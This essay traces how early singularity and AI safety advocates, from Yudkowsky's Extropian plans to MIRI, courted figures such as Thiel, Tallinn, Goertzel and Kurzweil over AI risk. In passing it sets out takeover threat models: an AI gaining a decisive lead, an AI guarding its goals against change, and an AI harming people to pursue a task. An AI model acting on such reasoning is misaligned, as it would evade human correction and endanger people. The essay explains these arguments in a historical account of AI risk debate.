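# How the early singularity and AI safety communities tried to win influential technologists over to AI risk

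## What were influential people asked to believe and to do?

Since the late 1990s, a small group of people has tried to persuade investors, scientists, company founders and public figures that very advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently take control from it, a danger usually called "AI risk" for short. The group hoped to win over, among others, the investor Peter Thiel, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some of these people gave money and some spoke out. Musk did both and also helped start AI companies.

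Early advocates mostly talked about the singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than people make further change very fast or impossible to foresee. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual tasks people can, later became the more common term. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A person can find these ideas fascinating without worrying about them.

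### The argument, and where listeners leave it

Nearly all versions of the case for worrying about AI have the same four steps: AI can surpass people, it may do so quickly, its goals will not be good for people by default, and work done beforehand can help.

*Four Background Claims* (2015) briefly defends the claim that AI can surpass people. Nate Soares wrote it as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit called the Singularity Institute until 2013. He argues that the genus *Homo* split from other genera only 2.8 million years ago, which was too little time for natural selection to build anything extremely complicated, so engineers can probably work out whatever makes people more capable than chimpanzees. People also do not seem to be as capable as a mind can be, since a simulated brain running at thousands of times normal speed would outperform the original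 without any improvement in design. Someone could reject this argument by holding that general intelligence does not exist, only a collection of special-purpose skills (Soares credits the economist Robin Hanson with versions of this view), or that people will need centuries to find the right algorithms. The estimate of centuries was easier to defend in 2015 than it is now. As MIRI's *The Problem* points out, the leading AI companies now say they want to build AI that can do anything a human can, and recent progress seems to have brought that within reach.

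The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives the classic argument for rapid progress. Once machines are better than people at designing AI, they can repeatedly improve their own intelligence, causing a rapid rise in ability called an "intelligence explosion". Soares's version assumes less. A machine that does science faster or better than people could gain a decisive technological lead, because people coordinate slowly. Soares thought this was the most uncertain part of the case. To the objection that no single system could out-compete the whole economy, and so would have to trade with everyone else, Soares replies that a selfish actor trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking what others have. Someone who expects slow progress can accept the rest of the argument and still feel no urgency, because people may be able to notice and correct bad behaviour in weak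 systems before strong ones exist.

Soares argues that a very capable AI might understand perfectly well what people want and have no reason to act on it. This is his answer to listeners who expect kindness to come with intelligence because people have grown more peaceful as they grew smarter. The AI would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. An AI with the goal of curing cancer would therefore keep that goal, and might find that the shortest route to a cure is to experiment on kidnapped people. The Singularity Institute used the name "Friendly AI" for AI whose goals stay good for people. The work is now called alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. The cancer example is somewhat dated because it assumes that programmers write an AI's goals into it, while developers now mostly train their systems on data. Training does not guarantee the intended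 goals either, so the worry still applies, though a machine-learning researcher may reasonably want to hear it in other terms.

Many people who accepted the earlier steps of the argument were not persuaded that early work can help. *SSC Discussion*, a 2015 thread on the web forum LessWrong, records one such case. The blogger Scott Alexander had divided the argument into five premises. He put more than 95% on each of the first three, which run from the eventual arrival of human-level AI to humanity's dependence on the goals of something far more capable. He put only about 50% on each of the other two, that useful research is possible now and that starting now is wiser than waiting. Each premise assumes the earlier ones, so the probabilities multiply. Someone with these numbers is close to certain about the danger but gives the whole argument a chance of about 21% (0.95³ × 0.5²) to 25%. Alexander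 argued for starting anyway, but many readers did not see the point and compared it to Alan Turing trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945 by locking up the punch cards.

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell stopped agreeing at the same point. In notes of a conversation with the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky (2011) agreed that an AI with the wrong goals could end humanity and that building a safe one first would be "astronomically beneficial". But he doubted that the Institute had the right team or the right approach, and more argument that superhuman machines were possible would not have resolved those doubts.

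Advocates have not always known which part of their argument people rejected. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter thought the real disagreement was about how soon AI would arrive, while another had mostly met people who did not believe that an AI would want to hurt anyone. Doubts about timing alone can be enough to reject the case. *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk to effective altruists, concedes that AI safety is not important if AI is 500 years away and some other dangerous technology is 20 years away, and adds that the speaker's initial argument had left this out. Numbering the claims helps because an advocate can then ask which one a listener disputes. *A critique of Soares' "4 background claims"* mentions a friend who did this and added that failing to break any of the claims meant agreeing with them. That seems too quick, because a listener who cannot refute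 any single claim may still have moderate doubts about several and, adding them up, decide to spend the year on something else.

### Five levels of response

Agreement with the argument is one thing and action is another, and accounts of who "supports" AI safety often blur them. Five levels keep them apart:

1. Interest in transformative AI. The person expects it or finds it exciting, reads about it, goes to events, perhaps invests in it.
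2. Private concern. The person thinks AI risk is real and says so to friends or colleagues.
3. Public endorsement. The person signs a statement, gives a talk or writes about the danger under their own name.
4. Money or working time for reducing the risk.
5. A change in the person's own conduct. A researcher gives up capabilities research (work that makes AI more able, as opposed to safer), a founder delays a product, or an investor turns down a profitable stake, because of AI risk.

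Only someone at the third level or beyond counts as an ally. People do not always move through the levels in order. For example, a donor may stay anonymous, and a signatory may keep the same job.

Suppose a hypothetical founder, Dana, sells her software company, reads a book about the singularity and flies to a conference on it. She tells everyone at dinner that machines will out-think people within her lifetime, and she invests some of her money in a start-up trying to build such machines. The conference organisers can truthfully say that a well-known founder attended. But Dana has stopped at the first level, because she has never considered that the machines might be dangerous.

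Karnofsky told the Singularity Institute's staff that "many impressive people are loosely connected with you", for instance as speakers at its conference, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. The staff replied by naming two people, Thiel and Tallinn.

Advocates also changed what they asked for. In 2011 the Institute wanted donors, researchers and a better reputation. MIRI now wants governments to halt development of the technology, and its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. Someone who puts the chance at 5% may be seriously worried and give money to research, but still decline to support a halt.

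### Who did the asking, and why they wanted prominent people

The earliest advocates came largely from the Extropians, a 1990s network of technology optimists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on the Extropians' mailing list, founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong with a set of essays on reasoning, and it became what the Institute called "a key venue" for recruitment. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until the university closed it in April 2024. Effective altruism, a movement to find the best ways of doing good and act on them, also took shape in Oxford and later became a main source of money for AI safety. The Future of Life Institute has the broader aim of steering powerful technology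 away from extreme large-scale risks, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). It held influential AI conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. The Center for AI Safety published a short statement on extinction risk in 2023, signed by Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, among others. MIRI describes these three as the most cited living scientists in AI.

These groups overlapped heavily. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the blog where Yudkowsky's essays first appeared began as a Future of Humanity Institute project. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study, treats the groups as a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. If that is right, endorsements from several of these organisations are weaker evidence than they look, because they may all go back to the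 same few people and texts.

Money was the most obvious reason to look for prominent allies. The Singularity Institute told Karnofsky that it spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, between a third and a half of the total.

The Institute also wanted credibility. Its *Strategic Plan* predicted that published research would make it more credible, and that credibility would help it raise funds and work with the most talented researchers. Credibility already helped its conference, the Singularity Summit, where well-known past speakers made it easier to book new ones. Karnofsky's reaction suggests that the Institute's reasoning was sound. When he heard that Tallinn was a supporter, he said that a conversation with Tallinn "might push me toward changing my mind", and he named patents, publications and commercially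 viable inventions as other things that would make the Institute more credible.

Advocates needed technical talent because so few people worked on the problem. The Institute planned to look for researchers at universities and mathematics olympiads. A decade later, one advocate still used a rough figure of 49 hours of other AI research for every hour on safety. At that ratio, AI researchers could double the safety effort by giving it 2% of their time. Advocates also wanted to influence the people building AI, because a solution to alignment would do little good if developers ignored it. *15 levers to influence frontier AI companies* explicitly assumes that, in most cases, making AI safer means influencing its developers.

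These aims could conflict, because the Institute wanted AI researchers' respect but was reluctant to do the kind of work they respected. Its staff told Karnofsky they were unsure about patents and commercial products, because releasing knowledge useful for building AGI could work directly against their mission. Karnofsky doubted this and suggested harmless products such as speech recognition. The staff broadly disagreed, though they said they were still discussing the question among themselves.

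### Direct and indirect appeals

In a LessWrong post, *Reshaping the AI Industry*, Thane Ruthenis (2022), the advocate with the 49-to-1 figure, classified the ways to influence the field. A direct appeal to insiders tells researchers and laboratory heads that their work is dangerous and asks them to change it. An indirect appeal gives them other reasons to work on safety: good pay, a less crowded field, problems that do not need vast computing power, and pleasant colleagues. Ruthenis thought that advocates had neglected indirect appeals because they seem to hide ulterior motives, and that being open about the motive would solve this. Top researchers would probably not respond, but newcomers might. Appeals to outsiders go to governments, the public, celebrities and billionaires, who can then put pressure on the laboratories. Ruthenis considered these risky, partly because they antagonise the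 insiders other advocates are trying to befriend. The remaining approaches change the research itself, either by finding safety projects that suit AI researchers' existing tastes or by changing those tastes.

Any of these appeals can be broad, aimed at a whole profession, or targeted, down to finding the argument that will convince one very important person. Ruthenis preferred targeted efforts because advocates can tell sooner whether they have worked. An appeal can also try to give someone new beliefs (Ruthenis calls this persuasion) or change the weight they give to beliefs they already hold (framing). Drawing on a paper about changing public opinion in general, Ruthenis wrote that persuasion works badly on people who know the subject well, and that a failed attempt makes the next one harder. Applying this to AI researchers was a plausible guess, and interviewers have since tested arguments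 on them more directly.

The scheme does not fit rich technologists well. Ruthenis classes billionaires as outsiders, but a billionaire can fund a laboratory and become an insider within a year.

### Why success is hard to judge

Most evidence about why someone was persuaded comes from their own later account, and people are unreliable judges of their own reasons. In the LessWrong thread about Alexander's post, one commenter interpreted the post as a favour to friends. When asked whether this meant Alexander was insincere, the commenter said no, but that friends shape what a person sincerely believes. *My personal cruxes* similarly allows that a listener might accept a step in the argument because other effective altruists seem smart and seem to accept it. Someone persuaded this way might honestly remember the argument but forget that other people's views had influenced them.

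Failed attempts at persuasion mostly went unrecorded, because people don't publish emails that were never answered. Karnofsky's notes are unusual because they record a conversation with a sympathetic listener who was not persuaded. The organisations' histories also come largely from insiders. Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, warns that the account "will not be unbiased, nor complete" and that the institute was often not the only early actor on its topics.

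AI itself was changing people's minds over the same years. *["Taking AI Risk Seriously"](thoughts by Critch)* 

appeared after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had taught itself to play Go better than any human. By its author's impression, informal discussion had by then moved on from whether AI was a concern at all to how to approach safety in the light of such progress. Sandberg likewise says that surprising advances in machine learning during the 2010s partly vindicated the institute's early interest in AI. When someone reads Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, watches machines improve for several years and then speaks out, no one can say how much of the credit belongs to the book.

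The hardest thing to establish is what a person would have done if no advocate had approached them. Gifts are the easiest case, because they have dates and amounts, and a donor to a tiny organisation would probably not have found it alone. Changes in conduct are much harder to attribute, since a founder who starts a "safe" AI company might otherwise have started an ordinary one, or none. An experimenter can show randomly chosen arguments to ordinary AI researchers and compare the results, but can't do this with the few founders and scientists whose choices mattered most, because none of them has a close equivalent who could be shown a different argument.

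## How did the first singularity advocates look for allies?

In late 1996, members of the Extropians' mailing list were discussing a form letter to interest strangers in the singularity. Yudkowsky, who was 17, wanted to include the claim that computers keep doubling in power, because people would easily understand it. When he met the objection that the claim was also easy to doubt, he answered in capitals that this was not philosophy but "memetic engineering". A meme here is an idea that spreads from person to person, and the Extropians used "memetics" for the craft of making ideas spread.

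Damien Sullivan (1996), another member of the list, thought this would fail with the most useful recruits, because they were the most likely to examine what they were told and would distrust the rest if they found the first claim silly. He argued for "sophisticated memes for sophisticated minds". He also worried about who might answer the letter, since he expected his own chances of surviving a singularity to depend on whether "nice" people or paranoid survivalists brought it about.

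The list also argued about money. When someone suggested raising funds at Star Trek conventions, Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Plan in Advance* that the money should come from venture capital or from one rich person, and that anything else was "just *asking* to become a cult". He expected that somebody wealthy would eventually be "stricken by a vision of the Singularity", perhaps "that Netscape guy" (presumably Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company). Until then, he wanted the Extropians to prepare action plans for every level of funding from $100,000 to $10 billion, a list of relevant researchers with their salaries, and a list of investors with how generous they were and how much control they liked to have.

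### The Plan to Singularity

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians. It was a very long strategy document for speeding up AI, with a target date of 2010. Its goal was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less capable than a person and redesigns itself until it is far more capable. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a superhuman AI had to arrive before nanotechnological war. In an early estimate quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving and added that this was why he was "not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept".

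The plan called for telling some groups more than others. Internet tycoons and programmers would hear the whole idea. Science-fiction fans and readers of *Wired* would hear a milder version, and politicians, television reporters and religious groups would ideally hear nothing until it was over. Yudkowsky admitted that this probably could not last, because someone else would spread the idea if his side did not.

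He still wanted the money to come from a rich individual. Charitable foundations pay for particular projects, while a private donor can let an organisation spend the money on whatever matters most at the time. He noted that even charities that ask the public for small gifts typically get 80% of their funding from a few large donors. So the main strategy was to win over one person rich enough to end the institute's money worries, and later to become the favourite charity of Silicon Valley's millionaires, a campaign he called the "Silicon Crusade".

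Yudkowsky had also thought about what could go wrong with such donors. In his "nightmare scenario", the seed AI is almost ready to run and the board consists of funders who "thought the Singularity sounded cool" but never adjusted to it emotionally. They lose their nerve and start demanding safety rules like those Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Yudkowsky's remedy was to make sure that the engineers could leave and take the code with them, though a few years later he would have welcomed a more cautious board.

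He had decided not to approach famous people directly. Most of those he wanted had a "don't-call-us-we'll-call-you policy", so they would have to read an article and get in touch first. From experience with his own website, he guessed that it took at least 1,000 readers to find one person who would help, or perhaps 100 if the readers were already comfortable with futuristic technology. He therefore planned to submit articles to outlets such as the technology site Slashdot and the science-fiction magazine *Analog*.

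One article could not contain everything, so Yudkowsky planned a sequence. A short first piece would interest readers and point them to web pages with more detail, which would lead to the technical material. He ranked audiences by "future shock level", the most advanced technology they were comfortable with, and advised against moving anyone up more than two levels at once. He also wanted readers to see the exciting parts before the long discussion of the apparent drawbacks. He thought this was honest as long as nobody used the excitement to persuade readers that there were no risks.

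The next day he condensed the advice into ten mock-biblical commandments, *Memetics* (2000). In plain English they are:

1. Ask the audience to take the subject seriously, and don't act as if you find it incredible yourself.
2. Keep your sense of humour.
3. Give people enough future shock to feel it, but not enough to make them run away.
4. Don't argue on an opponent's ground or follow the script a hostile interviewer expects.
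5. If you have strong feelings about the subject, make the audience feel them.
6. Avoid arguments people have learned to reject. Offer knowledge and an end to poor people's suffering before immortality and wealth.
7. Answer quasi-religious objections with higher ideals, such as healing the world, and don't rail against superstition.
8. Include web references.
9. Leave most caveats out of the article and put them on the web pages.
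10. Say only what is true, and make sure that it will still seem true to someone who later reads the whole story.

The last rule partly answers Sullivan, because a reader who investigates should not end up feeling tricked. But the ninth rule would still have lost Sullivan's careful reader, who looks for caveats in the first thing they read and may never read a second. A sequence that starts with excitement will also mostly recruit excited people, which was fine while the aim was to build AI as fast as possible.

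### From encouraging AI builders to warning them

By the time Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, Yudkowsky's thinking had begun to shift. The institute's official purpose, which Timelines quotes from its tax filings, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". His earlier plans had not included friendliness. He had assumed that any movement towards superhuman intelligence was good, and he began working on AI morality as a contingency plan in case that was wrong. He still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

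He had also begun trying to persuade AI researchers in person. In October 2000 Brian Atkins told the Extropians that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had heard Yudkowsky's talk on Friendly AI and was thinking about these issues. Yudkowsky replied that Minsky "hasn't gotten very far". By his account, Minsky had said something like an AI asked to prove the Goldbach conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers, might wipe people out to stop them interfering with its work. Yudkowsky considered this a beginner's version of the problem and thought Minsky had picked up nothing from the talk. Because Minsky did not want to discuss it further, Yudkowsky had "written him off unless something new pops up". That looks like a mistake. Minsky was a celebrated scientist who was already describing how a harmless goal could lead a capable machine to remove the people in its way, and stories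 of this kind later became a standard way of explaining AI risk.

Yudkowsky dates his full change of mind to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes realising that his AI proposals of 1997, so far as they were coherent, would have killed everyone. He had believed that a singularity could not go wrong if humanity survived long enough to have one. He concluded that he had to stop and say that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI.

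This made recruiting harder. Yudkowsky writes that people trying to build AGI give some respect to someone who asks for money to write code, but very little to someone who says "I'm not ready to write code." He had to bring that message to the people he had been cheering on. He once partly convinced a would-be AGI builder, who then lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Others replied that if they slowed down for safety, less careful projects would win. Yudkowsky had used that argument himself, and he thought it appealed to AI builders because they could easily imagine being overtaken but struggled to imagine killing everyone.

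The researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a more careful version in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that someone who tries to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably be beaten to AGI. Another commenter answered that getting there faster is pointless if you don't know that the result will be good. That is true for a single project choosing its own plan, but it doesn't address Legg's worry that someone else will finish first with a machine nobody has made safe.

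### Ray Kurzweil, a man with an idea

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil was the most famous person associated with the singularity, and he already believed it was coming. In June 2002, subscribers to SL4, a mailing list for people comfortable with the most extreme technological ideas, discussed whether he was an ally. Goertzel, an AI researcher trying to build AGI, thought Kurzweil was motivated partly by a desire to nudge the singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002) disagreed in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, writing that whenever he had raised with Kurzweil the idea of influencing the singularity, he had met "blank incomprehension".

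Yudkowsky's explanation was that Kurzweil wanted to convince audiences that the singularity would happen, which he supported with curves showing steady growth in computing power. Anyone who says that an action would make the singularity go better also admits that it could go worse, or not happen, if nobody takes that action. That admission sounds like a weakness to someone arguing that the singularity is inevitable. Yudkowsky had also asked Kurzweil why machines thinking a million times faster than people would not speed up technology, and Kurzweil had answered that this was another reason to expect computing power to stay on its existing curve. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil's singularity was ordinary technological progress continued for a few more decades.

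Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil's effect was probably good, though accidental, because readers of Kurzweil's books might search the web for "singularity" and find the institute. But he called Kurzweil "a man with an idea" and the institute's supporters "people with a cause", and ended the message by saying that he wished he knew how to turn one into the other.

Kurzweil defined a "singularitarian" as anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, in a definition reproduced on the UC Riverside mathematics department's website. Yudkowsky used the word for people working to bring the singularity about.

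Yudkowsky's account of how Kurzweil treats the risks is too harsh, though, at least for Kurzweil's later work. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has a long chapter on the dangers of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, in which Kurzweil concedes that there is no absolute protection against a hostile AI more intelligent than people. He rejects giving up these technologies wholesale and puts his hope largely in the values of the society that builds them. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) also has a chapter on perils and is again optimistic. When other technologists signed a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Kurzweil declined to join them. He thought that the letter's criterion was too vague and that those who paused would fall behind those who did not. He sees a danger and thinks that people's choices matter, but he has never made reducing that danger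 his main work.

The institute kept working with Kurzweil anyway. His website co-sponsored the institute's first conference in 2006, and he sat on its board from 2007 to 2010. One drawback was that outsiders could not tell the two views apart. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, John Horgan recalls that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

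### Ben Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel looked like a better prospect because he was willing to argue about details. By October 2000 he had read some of Yudkowsky's technical work, and the two were trading comments on SL4. Goertzel expected a friendly AI to grow more intelligent slowly, within an economy that people still ran. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that the rise would be very fast or, failing that, to get him to agree that designers should prepare for a fast rise even if he kept his own forecast.

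The following year Goertzel wrote an endorsement for the front of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length attempt to design an AI with good goals. He called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". In 2008 the institute, which existed to make AI safe, and Goertzel's company jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, his open-source project to build AGI, and Goertzel took the title of the institute's Director of Research. The relationship weakened after the institute's director, Tyler Emerson, handed over to Michael Vassar, and the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus.

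In 2010 Goertzel explained why he did not share the institute's central belief, in an essay that IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, carried on its website. He called the belief the "Scary Idea": anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or something close to it, will very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity and that its ethics were a very important problem. But he had found no clear argument that catastrophe was likely, so he put one together himself from four claims and examined each:

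- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Goertzel found this plausible, but thought that high intelligence might tend to bring some sense of connection with other beings.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into something that has no respect for them. Goertzel thought values were fairly robust, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms.
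- Once AGI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself so fast that people cannot stop it. Goertzel thought this possible, but only after an AI had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected the path there to be gradual.
- A fast rise that starts from anything other than a provably friendly design will very probably end badly. Goertzel did not know how likely this was and expected to learn from experiments with early systems.

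He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof, because it would rest on current physics, which may change, and on a precise definition of "friendly", which nobody has. The only design he knew of that might qualify was his own, and it needed far too much computing power to be practical. Rather than wait for a proof, he wanted researchers to build modest systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they behave, develop a theory from the results, and only then decide whether to continue or pause. Delay would also do harm, because people were dying of diseases that AGI could cure.

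The replies from the institute's sympathisers focused on the second claim, which they said Goertzel had misdescribed. The main worry was that programmers would fail to give a machine roughly human values at all, because they underestimate how complicated those values are. That the values would drift was a lesser worry. This is a good correction, and his point about the variety of human values doesn't answer it. Others asked how he could accept that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people value and still not be alarmed by his own project. He seems not to have been alarmed because he thought an explosion would come late and give warning. They also doubted his claim that Bostrom, along with Hanson and Kurzweil, rejected the Scary Idea, since Bostrom had warned against assuming that superhuman AI would resemble earlier technologies or human minds.

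The tone people took with Goertzel also mattered. He wrote the essay after readers filled his inbox and his blog's comments with messages saying that his work amounted to killing everyone. One reader compared continuing without complete certainty of safety to "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this person was probably not affiliated with the institute, but he associated the messages with its influence. The institute's next director, Luke Muehlhauser, was more diplomatic. His published exchange with Goertzel, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), starts with a list of things they agreed on, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course. Goertzel remained a friendly critic and continued working to build AGI.

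### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summits

Peter Thiel was the rich backer Yudkowsky had been hoping for since 1996. He had co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, and other investors watched where he put his money. The journalist Keach Hagey, in an excerpt from her book *The Optimist* that WIRED published in 2025, traces the acquaintance to a 2005 dinner of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology. *The Plan to Singularity* had predicted that wealthy supporters would read an article and get in touch, but a small gathering of people who already liked such ideas did more to win support than any magazine.

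According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, Thiel offered $100,000 in February 2006 to match other donations, and joined the institute's advisory board. In May 2007 he provided half of a $400,000 matching fund. His foundation eventually gave more than $1,627,000, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists the Thiel Foundation among donors who have given at least $500,000. Matching was useful to a small organisation because it gave others a reason to donate too.

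*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a 2006 post on the life-extension advocacy site Fight Aging!, recommended the institute to other campaigners as a model. It gave much of the credit to Emerson and said that Thiel's support carried great weight "in monied circles". Emerson wrote in to correct this, saying that Thiel had joined partly because he was impressed by the institute's objectives and "especially by Yudkowsky's work".

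It is less clear which objectives Thiel was supporting. In the comments on the same post, a reader called Kip asked why people who thought the singularity would probably be a disaster were trying to bring it about. Emerson replied that this was a complete misunderstanding, and that the institute wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible and to build it only if it was. Kip then quoted the institute's website, which still gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". Emerson conceded that some of the pages were four or five years out of date. Someone deciding whether to donate in 2006 could therefore have taken either message from the institute, and much of what it said would have appealed to a person who simply wanted faster technology.

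The Summit advertised in the post was a Stanford University event in May 2006 that the institute co-sponsored. Its speakers included Kurzweil, Thiel, Yudkowsky, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, a critic of much of the technology under discussion. The conference ran every year until 2012. Goertzel, who spoke at several, praised the institute in his IEET essay for inviting people who disagreed with it, and thought the Summits had played "a major role" in how society thinks about the future.

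A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), who did not admire the movement, described how its advocates came across at the 2009 Summit. On a panel with Yudkowsky and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, Thiel said that he had always wanted to be an entrepreneur and that, once he learned of the singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". De Grey recommended embarrassing people into seeing that they were wrong. Thiel disagreed, saying that people may have deep-seated reasons for their beliefs and that he preferred to explain his points. The reporter found Yudkowsky condescending even in front of a friendly audience and thought Thiel was easily the most charming person on stage.

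The Summits brought the institute attention and introductions. Tallinn told GiveWell (2011) that he considered them valuable, and Thiel invested in DeepMind after its founders had met him through the same circle. The Summits were less good at producing committed supporters. One commenter on GiveWell's (2010) post about the Summit was bothered that most arguments for working on existential risks, the risks that could end humanity, seemed as if they would sound equally good "regardless of almost any empirical facts", but also thought that most non-supporters were too dismissive. An advocate should be able to win over such a listener, but a day of talks about the far future did not provide the near-term, checkable results the commenter was asking for.

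At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. The institute wanted to concentrate on research and leave more of the outreach to others. As part of the deal it agreed to change its name, to avoid confusion between the two organisations, and it became MIRI. Yudkowsky's side was probably better off without the word "singularity" in its name.

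### Thiel turns against the cause

By 2023 Thiel considered Yudkowsky's influence a danger. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report based on Hagey's book, describes a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive that November. Thiel warned Altman about effective altruists inside the company and said that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". Thiel presumably didn't mean "half" literally, but if he was even roughly right, Yudkowsky's ideas had taken hold among the programmers, the other group *The Plan to Singularity* had proposed winning over. Thiel, the rich patron, was trying to limit the effect of those ideas.

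Thiel then made his opposition public. In February 2024 he explained his objections to rationalism to the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler (2024). That August he talked at length about AI, extinction and effective altruists on another podcast, transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* describes recordings of a closed-door lecture on 15 September 2025 in which he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky.

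Thiel appears to mean this as more than an insult. As *EA as Antichrist* reconstructs his argument, the Antichrist will promise peace and safety and use the promise to create a global state in which nothing progresses. In this account, AI is the only promising technology for avoiding that stagnation, so people who want to restrict it for safety's sake are helping to bring about what Thiel fears most. Part of the argument has force even without the theology, because enforcing a worldwide halt to AI would take a great deal of international power, and someone could reasonably worry about who would hold it. But the argument depends on AI being the smaller danger, which Yudkowsky disputes.

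Thiel may have changed less than the cause did. He has long argued that technological progress has slowed and that this is a disaster. In 2006 the institute intended to build a superhuman AI itself, and its website promised to speed up the singularity. The institute, now called MIRI, wants governments to stop anyone from building one. A donor who always wanted faster progress could support the first goal and oppose the second. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the institute was already warning publicly that AI could kill everyone when Thiel first gave it money, and he kept giving for years. He may have accepted the danger and later come to fear the proposed solution more, or he may have liked Yudkowsky's ambition without ever sharing his worry, and his gifts are consistent with both.

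## Why did written arguments convince Jaan Tallinn but not others?

In 2007 Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, came across "Staring into the Singularity", an essay Yudkowsky wrote when he still wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible. Tallinn had sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company, and he was looking for something to do. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he wrote a program that collected more than 1,000 of Yudkowsky's articles and blog posts, sorted them by date and formatted them for his phone. He then spent most of a year reading them.

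By the end, Tallinn believed that machines might exterminate people or dominate them as people dominate apes. He emailed Yudkowsky, introduced himself as "one of the founding engineers of skype" and offered to help. They talked for four hours at a bakery café near San Francisco. Yudkowsky recalls that Tallinn "actually, genuinely understood" both the concepts and the details, and says this is very rare. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000. By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000 and was funding 11 organisations.

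Tallinn was the kind of rich reader *The Plan to Singularity* had hoped for, though he needed far more than one magazine article.

In 2018 Tallinn said that the idea of recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, had persuaded him most. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, but Tallinn came across it on the blog where Yudkowsky was writing and found the explanation there very clear.

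Tallinn checked written arguments the way he checked programs. A computer does only what the programmer has spelled out, so he asked whether someone had specified each step of an argument or used a metaphor to cover a gap. If he couldn't find a bug, he gave the argument some probability, whoever had made it. This method has a limit, because programmers find many bugs only when they run the program, and nobody could test arguments about AI risk that way. Tallinn seems to have understood that. As more people proposed different ways for AI to go wrong, he spread his probability among them, though he missed having "one fairly crisp idea" to worry about. Ignoring credentials also let him take the institute seriously years before respectable scientists did. He later used his own reputation to promote the cause, starting with academics at Cambridge.

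### Tallinn argues with Karnofsky and Amodei

On 10 May 2011 Tallinn spoke by telephone with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky had said that such a conversation might change his mind about the institute. After the call, he and Tallinn argued by email for six weeks. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the emails with an edited transcript of the call.

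Karnofsky already took the danger seriously. In the GiveWell post about the Singularity Summit a year earlier, he had called it a shame that so many people laughed the subject off. Tallinn still had to convince him that the institute could do something useful about the danger.

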